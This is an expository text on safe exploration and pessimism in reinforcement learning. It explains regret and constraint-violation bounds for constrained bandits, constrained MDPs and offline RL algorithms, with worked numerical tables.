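With a positive gap, the agent needs to know μ only to limited precision. It can certify x = 0.7 as safe once it knows that μ is below 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. The pure exploration phase then lasts on the order of log T rounds and grows with 1/gap², so halving the gap makes it about four times as long. Afterwards, Safe-LUCB behaves like an ordinary optimistic algorithm, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound for the problem without safety constraints.

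This case is easier than it may sound. Amani and colleagues assume that the set of possible actions is convex, so the agent can choose any blend of two actions in it. With a linear objective, a positive gap then implies that the best safe action would still be the best without the safety limit. In the example, the agent reaches the equipment's limit of 0.7 before it reaches the cable's.

No finite amount of data is enough to certify the best action when the gap is zero. After m rounds of pure exploration, the agent's estimate of the limit is off by about 1/√m, so it loses about that much in every later round. Leaving out constants, the total regret over T rounds is about m + T/√m. For T = 1,000,000, the regret depends on m as follows.

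| Pure exploration rounds (m) | Lost while exploring | Lost afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The best m and the resulting regret are both of order T^(2/3). The same bound applies if the agent does not know the gap. Without a safety limit, regret would be of order √T, which is 1,000 when T is 1,000,000. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the gap during the run and stops pure exploration early if the gap turns out to be positive. It did better in simulation, but they did not derive a separate regret bound for it.

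They left open whether safety requires a loss of order T^(2/3) when the gap is zero. It probably does not, because their proof uses only the accuracy the agent had at the end of pure exploration, although the agent keeps learning afterwards. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023) describes a method that picks an optimistic action and scales it down until it lies in the pessimistic safe set. If the bounds on μ are 0.55 and 0.65, the optimistic choice is x = 0.91 and the scaled one is x = 0.77. The agent measures μ with every action, so the distance between the bounds shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t, and the loss from scaling down shrinks with it. That loss adds up to order √T over T rounds, even though the best action lies exactly at the limit.

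### How a safe policy pays for exploration

In a CMDP, the agent can also mix something safe with something unknown, but it mixes whole policies. Suppose it has a strictly safe policy with an expected cost of c₀, the limit is τ, and a new policy may cost as much as w. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the safe policy with probability λ and the new one with probability 1 − λ. Its expected cost is then at most

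λc₀ + (1 − λ)w.

This must not exceed τ. Solving for λ gives

λ ≥ (w − τ) / (w − c₀).

If the safe policy has a cost of 0.1, the limit is 0.2 and the new policy may have a cost of 1, then λ must be at least 0.8/0.9, or 89 per cent. If the safe policy has zero cost, λ only has to be at least 0.8/1, or 80 per cent, which allows more exploration.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses S-OPS, an algorithm that uses this rule. S-OPS chooses the new policy optimistically, picking one that looks good and could be safe. It then computes a pessimistic bound w on the policy's cost and uses w to set λ. Each time the agent runs the new policy, it gets data that can lower w, which lets it explore more often.

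| Upper bound on the new policy's cost | Share of safe episodes if the safe policy costs 0.1 | Share if it costs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.2 or less | 0% | 0% |

The agent can collect data on a policy before it knows whether that policy is safe. But the safety guarantee holds only on average over the random choice of policy. Once the agent has picked the new policy, the expected cost of that episode may be 1, five times the limit. SEGE gives more protection because a blend of treatments is itself a safe action. An engineer cannot always blend policies this way. For example, a robot must take either the cautious route or the unknown one, even if it chooses the cautious one nine times out of ten.

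Long episodes make the first trials even rarer. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same formula, using the highest possible cost for w. If a limit applies to a whole episode of 100 steps and each step can cost up to 1, w is 100. With the same limit of 0.2 and a safe policy that costs 0.1, the agent has to play the safe policy 99.9 per cent of the time at first.

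A strict limit has a similar effect. If the chance of a crash must average no more than 0.1 per cent per episode, an agent with a perfectly safe policy must use it in at least 99.9 per cent of episodes until it can show that the new policy won't crash every time.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, the first algorithm to combine zero violation in every episode with √T regret when transitions are unknown. It plays only the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit.

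This first stage can be long. In the simplest case, with one state, one step per episode, two actions, a million episodes and a 5 per cent probability of error, the algorithm's margin after n safe episodes is about 2√(20.3/n). If the safe policy has a cost of 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, the margin has to fall below 0.05, which takes about 32,400 episodes. In that many episodes, an agent that mixed policies at the initial rate of 11 per cent would have run a new policy about 3,600 times.

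### Why small slack is expensive

The mixing rule also shows how regret depends on slack. Dividing λ by 1 − λ gives the average number of safe episodes the agent needs for each exploratory one:

(w − τ) / (τ − c₀).

The number of safe episodes the agent needs per trial is the amount by which the new policy might exceed the limit, divided by the slack. If the possible excess is 0.8, the agent needs eight safe episodes per trial with a slack of 0.1, and 80 with a slack of 0.01.

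Suppose a new policy has a true cost of 0.15, and the agent's upper bound on that cost after n trials is 0.15 + 1/√n, capped at 1. The bound falls to the limit of 0.2 after 400 trials, and the agent can then run the policy freely. The total number of safe episodes needed before each of those trials measures the performance lost in finding this out.

| Cost of the safe policy | Slack | Safe episodes needed for 400 trials |
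|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 192 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 1,921 |

If the new policy's true cost is exactly 0.2, the agent can never be sure that the policy is safe. The possible excess after n trials is about 1/√n, which adds up to about 2√n over all n trials. To offset this with a slack of 0.1, the agent needs about 2,000 safe episodes for 10,000 trials and 20,000 for a million. Each safe episode loses at most a fixed amount of reward, so the regret is of order √T/slack. Zuo and Stradi prove a bound of this form for S-OPS in full CMDPs, where earlier work had only shown a dependence on 1/slack².

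OptPess-LP has an additional term of order 1/slack² when the slack is below 1. The term reflects the initial waiting period, because the agent has to estimate the safe policy's cost to within a fraction of the slack, and halving the permitted error takes four times as much data. In the two-action example, raising the slack to 0.2 would shorten the wait from 32,400 episodes to about 8,100.

An agent may be able to find a policy with more slack than the one it started with. For example, a cautious driving policy might be only just within the limit, while an undiscovered policy is far safer. Zuo and Stradi write d for the slack of the known policy and ρ for the largest slack that any policy can achieve. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a large slack, relying on the original safe policy to stay within the limit. It stops searching when the pessimistic estimate of a policy's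 slack is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ. It then relies on that policy to stay within the limit while it learns about rewards.

The search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, and the total regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 without constants and logarithms. S-OPS, which keeps its original safe policy throughout, has a bound of √T/d = 100,000. Both algorithms allow rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes but require costs to follow a fixed distribution.

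Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm that respects the limit in all episodes with high probability. The first term comes from policies whose cost is too close to the limit for the agent to tell whether they exceed it. Suppose a rewarding policy costs either 0.200 or 0.201, and the limit is 0.2. Over a million episodes, the agent cannot reliably tell the two cases apart. To stay within the limit in either case, it has to use a less rewarding policy, which costs 0.1, in about 1 per cent of episodes. That is about 10,000 episodes, which matches √T/ρ.

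The second term comes from having to find a policy with more slack. In the proof's example, two rewarding actions look alike, but only one is safe by a large margin. Until the agent knows which one, it can give them a combined probability of only about d/ρ. Trying either action provides information of order ρ², so the agent gains only about dρ per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to find out.

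In this setting, safety multiplies the leading term by 1/ρ and adds a one-time loss that is larger if the agent starts with little slack, but it doesn't change the exponent of T. If √T/ρ is larger than what the agent could gain by improving on its safe policy, the designer may still prefer not to let it explore.

### Learning without a known safe policy

When a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows what it is, the agent may violate the safety limit in its first trials, before it has learned anything. Algorithms for this case are designed to keep the total violation small.

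Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires the cost of some strictly safe policy as input, but not the policy itself. It starts with a limit slightly stricter than the real one and relaxes it as data accumulate. The total violation stays below a constant, but only if later episodes below the real limit are allowed to offset earlier ones that exceeded it.

The constant can be very large. One of its terms is of order H⁵S³A/slack², where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For 5 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a slack of 1, this term is 12.5 million, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. Since the cost of an episode is at most 5, the guarantee would hold even if the agent behaved as badly as possible for more than two million episodes.

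Zuo, Wang and He's algorithm, FlexDOME, limits violations without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. It also tightens the safety limit at first, by a margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. The margin must shrink no faster than the errors in the agent's policy, so that from some point on it covers them in every episode. FlexDOME adds terms to its objective that prevent the policy from swinging between safe and unsafe behaviour. Its total violation is then nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically with T.

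The margin reduces reward because the agent avoids policies that would be safe. A margin of t^(−1/6) sums to order T^(5/6) over T episodes, and the strong regret has the same order. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. FlexDOME needs 64 times as many episodes to halve its average loss per episode, whereas an algorithm with √T regret needs four times as many.

Safe learning does not always require this slower rate. Zuo and Stradi list an earlier algorithm, CV-OPS, that has √T regret and a constant violation without cancelling, and it also starts without a known safe policy. That constant is of order 1/ρ⁴, which is 10,000 for ρ = 0.1. FlexDOME has stronger guarantees in other respects. It does not let regret cancel, and its guarantee covers the last policy it learns, whereas many other algorithms have guarantees only for an average of all their policies.

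Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. It kept violations close to zero, while two other algorithms oscillated and kept accumulating violations. However, the researchers multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too conservative. The experiment therefore supports the design but does not test the guarantee, and it averages only five runs.

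Step-wise limits raise a different problem, because the agent has to find out which individual actions are unsafe. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) present SVAE, an algorithm that requires only that some safe policy exists. It is optimistic about costs, treating an action as possibly safe until the data show otherwise. Its regret and its violation without cancelling are both of order √T in the worst case.

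Ruling out an action that exceeds the safety limit by g takes on the order of 1/g² trials. An excess of 0.1 takes about 100 trials to detect, for a total violation of about 10, while an excess of 0.01 takes about 10,000 trials, for a total violation of about 100. The smaller excess leads to a larger total violation because it takes much longer to detect. If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the total violation grows only logarithmically with T.

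An action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. Suppose it is harmless in itself but has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a state where both available actions exceed the limit by 0.1. Ruling out both takes about 200 visits to that state, and the agent must try the first action about 20,000 times to get there that often. Zuo and colleagues prove that some performance loss of this kind is unavoidable, even when the rewards are easy to learn.

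CSTRL, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, handles both kinds of limits while balancing several rewards, such as speed and energy use. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost, every policy it runs is safe with high probability. If it knows the policy but not its cost, it can run the policy repeatedly to estimate the cost and still have no violations. If it knows neither, it first has to look for a strictly safe policy, and the total violation is bounded by a constant.

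The table compares these guarantees for a slack below 1. It leaves out logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps.

| Algorithm | What the agent must know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A strictly safe policy and its cost | √T/d + 1/d² | None in any episode |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | √T/d, plus a term that does not grow with T | Bounded total, with cancelling |
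| FlexDOME | The slack of some strictly safe policy | T^(5/6), without cancelling | Nearly constant total, without cancelling |
| SVAE | That a safe policy exists | √T | √T in total over all steps, without cancelling |
| MA-OPS | A strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) | None in any episode |
| CSTRL | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Final policy falls short by 1/(d²√T) | None in any episode, or at any step with a limit |

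A safety limit can also make learning easier. The number of trials an agent needs to compare policies depends partly on how much their rewards vary by chance, so a limit that rules out the actions with the most unpredictable results makes the remaining policies easier to compare. SVAE therefore explores less where rewards vary little. If the rewards of all safe policies are completely predictable, SVAE's regret grows only logarithmically with T for a fixed difficulty of identifying unsafe actions.

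## Why does pessimism work when learning from a fixed dataset?

Pessimism works on a fixed dataset because it keeps the agent from choosing actions that look good only by luck. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent gets a record of past states, actions and rewards, and must find a good policy from it without any trials of its own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among the possible uses. All of these involve people, whom nobody can simulate accurately and whom an agent could harm by experimenting. The data can instead come from logs of normal operation, such as records of the treatments doctors chose and how their patients fared.

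An online agent that overestimates an action will try it and discover the error, as the optimist with the two slot machines did after 27 pulls. An offline agent cannot try the action while learning, so the error stays in its policy until someone uses it.

### How averages mislead

Suppose a dataset contains results for 101 arms. One has a true value of 0.7 and averaged 0.69 over 1,000 trials. The other 100 have a true value of 0.5, and each was tried once, with a reward of either 0 or 1. About 50 of them will have an average of 1. An agent that picks the arm with the highest average will choose one of these and earn an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.7. It avoids this mistake only if all 100 single trials returned 0, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

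More data on the poor arms would help, but slowly. With ten trials each, about 17 of the 100 arms would still average 0.7 or more. Reducing the chance of a mistake to below 1 per cent would take around 100 trials each, or 10,000 trials of poor arms in total.

Picking the highest of several averages introduces a bias, because the highest is likely to be an overestimate. This is called the optimiser's curse. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) points out that it affects any search for the best policy using a finite dataset, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased. To counteract it, the agent needs estimates that are deliberately too low.

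Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse a pessimistic rule that subtracts

√(ln(2A/δ) / 2n)

from each average, where A is the number of arms, n is the number of trials of the arm in question and δ is a small probability of error. With 101 arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 2.04 for an arm with one trial and 0.06 for an arm with 1,000. The lucky arms drop from 1 to −1.04 and the well-tested arm from 0.69 to 0.63, so the agent picks the well-tested arm.

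Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that picking the arm with the highest average reward in the data can fail even when the dataset is large. For every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a bandit problem in which the best arm accounts for over 90 per cent of the data, yet this rule loses almost 0.3 per round in expectation. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

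In an MDP, one lucky result can also distort earlier decisions. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms, one with the 100 barely tested arms and one with the well-tested arm. If it values each room by the highest average among its arms, the first room gets 1 and the second 0.69, so the agent chooses the wrong room. Neural networks can also assign high values to actions that are not in the dataset, and no data exist to correct those values, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The survey reports that in 2019 experiments, standard algorithms trained on a fixed dataset did worse than the policy that had collected it, even when that policy was mediocre.

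### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the penalty to MDPs with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. It assumes episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the last step:

1. For each state and action, it uses the dataset to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. After the last step, there is no next state and the value is 0.
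2. It subtracts a penalty Γ, which is large where the dataset contains little relevant information.
3. It moves any result below 0 up to 0, and any result above the number of remaining steps down to that number, because true values cannot lie outside this range.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest result. That result becomes the value of the state when the algorithm moves back one step.

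The first two operations form the pessimistic backup:

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁(s, a) − Γₕ(s, a).

Here r̂ₕ is the estimated reward at step h, and P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ is the estimated average value of the next state.

In the two-room example, the barely tested arms now have a value of 0 because step 3 raises their negative results to 0. The room that contains them is therefore also worth 0, while the other room is worth 0.63. If the agent knows which door leads where, it chooses the other room without needing a further penalty for the first decision.

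With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ must be at least as large as the error in step 1's estimate for all states, actions and steps at once. The error is the absolute difference between the estimate and what the same calculation would give with the real rewards and transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier. A huge penalty always meets this condition, but the guarantee gets weaker as the penalty grows, so the designer wants the smallest valid one.

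### What pessimism removes

A policy's suboptimality is the expected reward it loses per episode compared with the best policy. Jin and colleagues split it into three terms, which are easy to calculate for the 101 arms. In the table, "estimate" means the average for an agent that trusts averages and the lower bound for a pessimistic agent.

| Term | Calculation | Agent that trusts averages | Pessimistic agent |
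|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Estimate minus true value, for the chosen arm | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | True value minus estimate, for the best arm | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Optimisation error | Estimate for the best arm minus estimate for the chosen arm | −0.31 | 0 |
| Suboptimality | Sum | 0.20 | 0 |

The agent's choice is spuriously correlated with the errors in its estimates because both depend on the same data. If someone had picked an arm before seeing the data, the error for that arm would be zero on average. But the agent picks an arm because the arm's estimate is high, and the estimate may be high because of an error.

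A valid penalty ensures that the pessimistic estimate is never above its true counterpart, so the first term cannot be positive. The third term cannot be positive either, because the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. That leaves the second term, which is at most 2Γ per step: Γ for the possible error in the estimate and another Γ for the penalty itself. The suboptimality of PEVI is therefore at most

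2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy, π*, would visit. Pessimism actually increases the second term, from 0.01 to 0.07 in the example. In return, the agent's loss no longer depends on how badly the dataset covers the other 100 arms.

No method can eliminate the intrinsic uncertainty. Suppose the agent knows that one arm is worth exactly 0.70. A second arm is worth either 0.68 or 0.72, and the dataset contains 100 trials of it. The average of those trials has a standard error of about 0.046, so the agent cannot reliably tell which value is correct. Under any rule, it will sometimes pick the wrong arm and lose 0.02.

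### The bound for linear MDPs

Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of each state and action. If φ(s, a) is the list of features, the penalty is

Γₕ(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a)).

The matrix Λₕ sums up how much data there is for each combination of features at step h. The factor β is of order dH, up to a logarithmic term. Substituting this penalty into the general bound gives a suboptimality of at most

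2β · Σₕ E_π*[√(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ)].

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset at that step. Suppose the best policy always follows the same four-step path. If the dataset contains 399 records for each of the first three steps and three for the last, the sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.65. With 99 records for the last step, it would be 0.25. Records of other paths do not affect the sum.

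When actions share features, the agent can also learn about an action that is not in the dataset. Suppose the only feature is the dose of a drug, and the dataset contains 100 patients who received a dose of 0.5. Then Λ is 100 × 0.5² + 1 = 26, and the square root for a dose of 1 is 1/√26, or about 0.20, even though no patient in the dataset received that dose. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the effect is linear in the dose.

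For every offline algorithm, the matching lower bound gives a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the suboptimality to the sum above, without the factor 2β, is at least a fixed constant. PEVI is therefore optimal in the worst case, up to the factor β. This factor is substantial, since dH is already 100 for ten features and ten steps. If the dataset covers the best policy well, the bound for K episodes is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K. With the same numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 100,000 episodes for the bound to fall below 10, the highest reward an episode can yield.

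The guarantee holds no matter how the people who collected the data chose their actions, as long as the data come from the MDP in which the agent will act. Medical records can violate this condition. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and the records don't mention how patients looked, the drug will appear better than it is. More records would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

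### Why one good policy is enough

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C, the smallest number for which

d(s, a) ≤ C · μ(s, a)

holds for every state-action pair. Here d(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends on the pair, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the dataset. C is 1 if the policy itself produced the data, and infinite if the policy would do something that the dataset never contains.

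In the example with 101 arms, the well-tested arm accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 trials, so the coefficient for always picking it is 1.1. For each of the other arms it is 1,100. Without pessimism, the standard guarantee depends on the worst coverage of any policy the agent might choose. With pessimism, it depends only on the coverage of the policy used for comparison. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the loss is √(C/N) for N trials:

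| Guarantee | C | Bound for 1,100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Without pessimism | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| With pessimism | 1.1 | 0.03 |

A bound of 1 is worthless here, since no reward is higher than 1.

Covering every policy can be infeasible in longer tasks. Jiang and Xie describe an environment in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are over a million sequences, so the largest coefficient is over a million for any dataset. But a dataset that covers one good sequence can still have a small coefficient for that sequence.

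The comparison policy does not have to be the best one. If a 102nd arm had a true value of 0.9 but only one trial, the pessimistic agent would probably miss it, but it would still do almost as well as the arm worth 0.7. The agent can also outperform the people who produced the data. Suppose doctors gave the better of two treatments to only 30 per cent of patients, and the dataset contains thousands of patients for each treatment. The agent will choose the better treatment every time, whereas an agent that imitated the doctors would choose it 30 per cent of the time.

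Imitation has an advantage, however, when the data come from an expert. If the best arm makes up more than half of the dataset on average, an agent can pick the most frequent arm, and its expected loss falls exponentially with the number of trials. With C = 1.1, that loss is below 1 in 50,000 after 20 trials. The pessimistic rule's guaranteed bound on loss shrinks much more slowly, as 1/√N. But if the best arm makes up less than half of the data, picking the most frequent arm can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their pessimistic rule is optimal in both cases.

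This drawback disappears when the agent faces at least two situations and has to choose an arm in each, as a doctor does with different types of patients. The pessimistic rule then has the best possible rate for every C and does not require C as an input. For MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove nearly the same result, with a gap for datasets of nearly expert quality.

The theory is less complete for the nonlinear functions that practical systems use. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves a tight bound for a pessimistic algorithm with such functions. But the proof assumes that the dataset covers everything well enough to tell any two candidate functions apart, and pessimism is much less necessary with data that good.

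### Judging whole policies

A penalty at every step can add up to too much pessimism. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind whose strength, w, is between −0.5 and 0.5. It earns 0.5 − w on the way out and 0.5 + w on the way back. The trip always earns 1, because the wind lowers the earnings on one leg by as much as it raises them on the other. But either leg alone could earn as little as 0, so an algorithm that assumes the worst at each step values the trip at 0.

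*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by applying pessimism only once, at the starting state. For each policy, the method finds every value function consistent with the dataset, meaning that the function's value at each step roughly equals the recorded reward plus its value at the next step. It takes the lowest starting value among these functions, then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For the drone, every consistent function gives a starting value of 1.

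This method also needs the data to cover only the comparison policy well. In linear problems with few actions, its guarantee requires about d times less data than PEVI's. A dataset always covers the policy that produced it. So if the set of candidate value functions is rich enough, the method's output can be worse than that policy by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With such a guarantee, a hospital could replace an old treatment rule with little risk of doing worse on average.

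The method is hard to compute because it has to evaluate every candidate policy. Xie and colleagues also give a faster version, PSPI, which improves a policy gradually, but its general error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/5). Halving that bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the slower version.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter construct the least pessimistic estimate of a policy's long-run reward that still makes the probability of overestimating that reward fall at a chosen rate as data accumulate. It works even with a single unbroken record from an unknown policy. However, computing the estimate exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of their approximate method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

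The worst case also depends on the goal. Suppose arm A always yields 0.5 and arm B always yields either 0 or 1, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that maximises its worst possible reward picks A, and has a regret of 0.5 if B yields 1. Picking either arm with equal probability limits the expected regret to 0.25 in both cases, but the agent then earns only 0.25 on average if B yields 0. Jiang and Xie treat the goal as the designer's choice. When a low reward means harm to a patient, the worst possible reward is usually more relevant than regret.

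### Practical methods

Practical systems use neural networks, for which nobody has a reliable way of computing a valid penalty at every state and action. Engineers therefore use approximations, which Rashidinejad and colleagues sort into three groups:

- Model-based methods learn a model of the environment and make it pessimistic where data are scarce.
- Value-based methods, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the estimated values of actions that are not in the dataset.
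- Policy-based methods penalise the agent for departing from the policy that produced the data.

In experiments from around 2020, policy-based methods did better on data from near-experts, and model-based methods did better on data from random behaviour. Users often didn't know which kind of data they had, which made it hard to choose a method.

Jiang and Xie explain why these approximations lose the theoretical guarantees. One common shortcut computes PEVI's penalty from the last layer of a neural network, as if that layer's outputs were the known features of a linear MDP. Penalties for departing from the data have a different weakness, which also affects language-model training. They usually grow only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. If the new policy makes each of 20 actions twice as likely, the whole sequence becomes about a million times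 as likely, but the penalty rises only to about 14.

The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty, the type of network and other settings without testing the resulting policies. Importance sampling can evaluate a policy from old data by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the policy would have made more likely. But if the data come from random choices between two actions over 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches a given fixed sequence of actions. Choosing between two estimates of a policy's value is also hard, even if one of them is exactly right. BVFT, a method from 2021, can do this only if the data have good coverage.

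*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) reports that researchers often avoided this problem by tuning their methods extensively online without documenting it, which made fair comparisons difficult. The older benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about what a hospital could achieve from its records alone, since it could not try out dozens of policies on patients to find the best settings. The paper proposes an evaluation protocol that states how much online tuning each method uses. Under this protocol, the paper's new methods, TD3-AWR and MoBRAC, substantially outperform established ones.

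Researchers still disagree about how much explicit pessimism is needed. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that adding a pessimistic component improves other offline methods on standard benchmarks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead presents NEUBAY, a Bayesian algorithm, and proves that a Bayesian approach has an advantage in some cases.

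In the example with 101 arms, a Bayesian agent can choose correctly without a penalty. If it starts by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each arm, a single success raises its estimate for that arm to 2/3, not to 1. Its estimate for the well-tested arm is 0.69, so it chooses that arm. But if the well-tested arm had averaged 0.60, the agent would have picked one of the lucky arms, which are really worth 0.5. The pessimistic agent would have stayed with the well-tested arm. The Bayesian agent therefore depends on a realistic prior. The pessimistic agent avoids this dependence but passes up some potentially good arms.

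### Who takes the risk

Pessimism makes good use of past trials, but it provides no information about untried actions. Like the pessimist with the two slot machines, an offline agent never finds out whether an arm it avoids is better. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions, even ones whose true value may be high.

If the agent reaches a state the dataset does not cover, for example after an equipment failure, PEVI typically gives every action a value of 0, so the agent's choice is arbitrary and may be dangerous. A designer who expects such situations has to supply a fallback, such as a shutdown or a call for help.

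A dataset has good coverage only if someone has already taken a variety of actions. If doctors always gave the same treatment in the same situation, their records would contain no direct evidence about the alternatives. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of some systems add a small amount of random choice so that the data will be useful later. If a clinic chose randomly among five treatments for 5 per cent of its 100,000 patients, about 1,000 patients would be randomly assigned to each treatment, including the worst one. Online training after offline learning can also fill gaps in the data, but it exposes people or equipment to new trials.

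Even Heaven or Hell becomes easy with the right data. An agent that knows outcomes are not random needs only one record of someone choosing the action that leads to heaven. But the person who made that choice without any information had a 50% chance of going to hell.

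## When does caution stop an agent from learning?

Caution stops an agent from learning when the action it avoids is the only one that could prove it wrong, as happened to the pessimist with the two slot machines. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. Unlike an agent that has fallen off a cliff, this one could get out at any time, but nothing it observes gives it a reason to.

### One trial in 1,000 steps

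Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. It can also use one step on a trial that gives no reward but has a 30 per cent chance of revealing an action that gives 0.9 per step. The table shows the total reward in two versions of the problem. In the first, the agent loses only the one step if the trial fails. In the second, a failed trial leaves it in a trap where it gets no reward.

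| Choice | Total if the trial would succeed (30%) | Total if it would fail (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Try once, failure costs one step | 899.1 | 499.5 | 619.4 |
| Try once, failure is a trap | 899.1 | 0 | 269.7 |

An agent might judge each choice by its 10th percentile, the upper edge of the worst 10 per cent of outcomes. In the first version, it compares 499.5 with 500 and refuses the trial. Refusing saves half a unit if the trial would have failed and forgoes about 400 if it would have succeeded. At the next step the agent faces almost the same comparison, with the same 30 per cent, so it refuses again. On average, the trial would remain worthwhile as long as at least six steps were left.

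In the second version, refusing is also right on average, because 500 is well above 269.7. The trial would need a 56 per cent chance of success to be worth making, compared with about 0.13 per cent in the first version.

Under the percentile rule, the agent makes the same choice in both versions. Failure has a probability of 70 per cent, so the agent refuses at any percentile up to the 70th and tries at any higher one. The choice depends on whether failure is worse than 500, but not on how much worse it is.

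### A quantile in the Bellman backup

Song and colleagues build this kind of caution into planning for full MDPs. Their agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, about which it has a prior that it updates with data. Planning relies on the Bellman backup, which values a state by adding the immediate reward of the best action to the discounted average value of the next state. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty at this point, whereas Song and colleagues replace the average with a quantile:

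V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ · ρ_α(P·V) }.

Here γ is the discount factor and P·V is the average value of the next state under one possible set of transition probabilities P. The agent isn't sure which P is correct, so it has a range of possible values for P·V, and ρ_α returns the value at quantile α of that range. With α = 0.1 the agent is pessimistic, and with α = 0.9 it is optimistic.

This quantile reflects only epistemic uncertainty. If the agent knows that an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, the quantile of P·V is 0.5 for every α. Suppose instead that the agent initially considers every probability of reaching the state worth 1 equally likely, and that half of its trials then lead there.

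| Trials of the action | Value at α = 0.1 | Value at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Song and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps visiting every state, the estimate for any fixed policy and quantile approaches the policy's true value at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Pessimism about an action therefore fades if the agent keeps taking it, but the first row of the table continues to apply for as long as the agent avoids it.

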